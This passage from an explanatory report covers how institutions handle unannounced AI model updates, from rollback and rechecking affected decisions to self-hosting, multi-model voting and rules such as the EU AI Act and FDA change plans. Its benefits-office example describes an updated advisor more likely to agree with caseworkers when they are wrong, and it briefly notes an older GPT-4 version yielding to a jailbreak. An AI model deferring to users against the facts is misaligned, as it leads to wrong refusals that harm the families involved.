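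Staff should also be able to restore the old model name, prompt and settings quickly, without waiting for the next software release, and they should practice doing it once. They can't go back after the provider retires the old version, so a switch on the last day is irreversible. OpenAI says that some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but they have to arrange this with OpenAI's sales team.

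### After the switch

The institution should keep monitoring the advisor with the low-effort checks and regression tests described earlier. It should also follow up on real outcomes, such as rulings on appeals, as they arrive.

The people who use the advice need to know how the advisor has changed, because they learned when to trust it by using the old version. Announcing that the model has been upgraded isn't enough. An institution could, for example, tell caseworkers that from Monday the advisor will handle routine claims better but will be more likely to agree with them when they are wrong. It could also ask them to enter the facts of a claim before giving their own opinion, and name someone to contact about odd answers.

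If a fault is discovered, the institution has to find the decisions it may have affected. If a model version was faulty, the saved records show which answers came from that version. But a fault in how the provider served the model may not change the recorded model name, so the institution has to rely on the dates the provider gives.

Suppose the advisor gave 4,000 answers during the faulty period, and 600 of them contributed to refusals of support. The office should recheck all 600, because a wrong refusal can leave a family without help. For the other 3,400, it can start with a random sample of 300. If the sample contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1% (at the usual 95% confidence level), or at most about 34 wrong answers among the 3,400. If it contains several, the office has reason to recheck the rest. Staff should work from the rules and the original documents, since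 the same advisor could repeat the fault. The office then has to correct any wrong decisions and tell the families.

### Staying on the old version

An institution that dislikes an update can stay on its snapshot for a while, but it then misses the update's improvements too. Suppose 5% of the benefits office's 2,000 weekly questions come from a caseworker who is pressing for a wrong answer, and the rest resemble the archived cases. At the accuracies measured in the test, moving to the new version would prevent 95 wrong answers a week on ordinary questions and add 30 on questions where caseworkers press for the wrong one. The office may still be right to wait if those 30 would do more harm than the 95, but while it waits, its clients remain exposed to the errors the new version would prevent.

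The office might avoid the choice by changing the product. The new version got most of the failed pressure cases right once the office removed the pressure. A form that asks for the facts of a claim, with no field for the caseworker's opinion, could therefore prevent many of the new errors. The office would need to test this too, because caseworkers can still argue with the advisor in follow-up messages.

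Old versions also keep their old weaknesses. In Chen and colleagues' study, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered harmful requests far more often than the June version when the requests included a known jailbreak. A provider can protect an old model by adding a filter around it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but the filter may change the advisor's behavior even though the customer chose to keep the old version.

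Delaying an update makes the eventual change larger. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026 and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as its replacement, so a customer who keeps GPT-5 until then will skip at least six releases. Customers who wait test less often, but when the deadline arrives they have less experience with how the new model behaves. A reasonable compromise is to test most new versions and adopt only some.

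### Running the model oneself

An institution that runs an open-weight model on its own computers decides when the model changes. Facchini treats this as the case where an ordinary audit works, because the institution accountable for the advice also controls the advisor. The institution can also keep using the model after a hosting service withdraws it. Together AI withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service used in Facchini's study, but anyone with suitable hardware can still run the model because DeepSeek published the weights.

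The institution takes on the provider's work in return. It has to buy or rent the chips, install security updates and keep the service available. It can also cause version drift, for instance if it stores the weights at lower precision to save memory or updates the software that runs the model. It should therefore record these changes as carefully as it would record a change of model, and run the regression test after each one. The model it can afford to run may also be weaker than the best commercial ones, and a stable model is not an improvement if its judgment is poor.

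Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company gives less control, because the host can change the software or replace the model. The institution can at least move the same weights to another host.

Customers of closed models have no such option. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retires models because keeping them publicly available is costly and complex. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models and hopes to make past models available again someday, but preserved weights alone don't let a customer rerun earlier tests on a retired model.

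### Using several models

An institution that also uses an advisor from a second provider can keep working if the first advisor disappears, since the two seldom change on the same day. Comparing their answers can also reveal a change in the first advisor, even when the correct answers aren't known. Suppose the two normally disagree on 15% of 500 weekly questions, and one week the rate rises to 22%. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between two weeks less than 1% of the time. Either one of the advisors has changed or the questions have, and the institution should find out which.

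Consulting several models improves the advice itself only to the extent that their errors differ. If three advisors are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If the three always give the same answer on half of the questions and their errors are unrelated on the rest, the vote is right about 85% of the time.

Voting can't correct a bias that all the models share, such as the preference for elite graduates. A fund that polled models from all five providers in Facchini's study would probably see them agree and might mistake that for confirmation. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve similarly asks banks to consider what happens when several models depend on the same assumptions or data.

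Each additional model also needs its own tests, and updates are frequent. Google alone released four versions of its main Flash model between May 19 and September 2, 2026. An institution with limited staff may do better with one main advisor and one tested substitute than with a panel of models it doesn't have time to test.

### What the rules require

Four sets of rules show how differently regulators treat a change that an outside provider makes without telling anyone.

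Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

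A silent model change does not trigger a new audit, because the deadline depends only on the date of the last one. If an auditor tested a hiring tool built on gemini-3.7-flash in late August 2026, the audit would count until late August 2027, even though Google replaced the model on October 8. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so an employer has reason to retest sooner.

The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on uses it classes as high-risk, including hiring and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. A European benefits office would therefore be affected. Facchini notes that screening start-ups for investment is not on the list.

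The company that puts a high-risk system on the market must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, then collect and analyze data on its performance for as long as it is in use. The company must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Institutions that use the system must monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend use if it seems to pose a serious risk.

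An unannounced change can therefore trigger a new assessment, because the definition depends on the change's effect, but someone has to notice the change first. The Act requires the company selling the system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs, yet Facchini finds no set notice period for changes to the underlying model. For most of the listed uses, the company would also carry out the new assessment itself, without an outside examiner.

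In 2026, the EU's lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A system already on the market when the duties begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, so an update could bring an older system under the Act. Systems for public authorities must eventually comply anyway.

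**Medical devices in the United States.** The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with an AI-enabled device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, their benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will test and introduce them. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

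Such a plan would not normally cover a silent change by an outside model provider, because the manufacturer has neither specified nor tested the change. If the change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer generally needs a new FDA review. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have also incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that calls for written agreements, where applicable, that suppliers will give notice before changing what they supply. Facchini found no such guarantee in the providers' published terms, so a manufacturer would probably have to negotiate its own contract or run the model itself. These rules do not cover a general chatbot that a doctor consults, if it is not a medical device.

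On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk at banks. In the new guidance, they ask banks to validate models bought from vendors and to keep checking that those models are accurate and fit for purpose, even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, so regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act on unsafe practices.

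A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The monitoring that the guidance recommends should therefore reveal an unannounced update to a bank's credit-scoring model, but the guidance does not cover updates to the language model that advises the bank's loan officers. The regulators leave it to the bank's own risk management to decide which controls are appropriate for that advisor.
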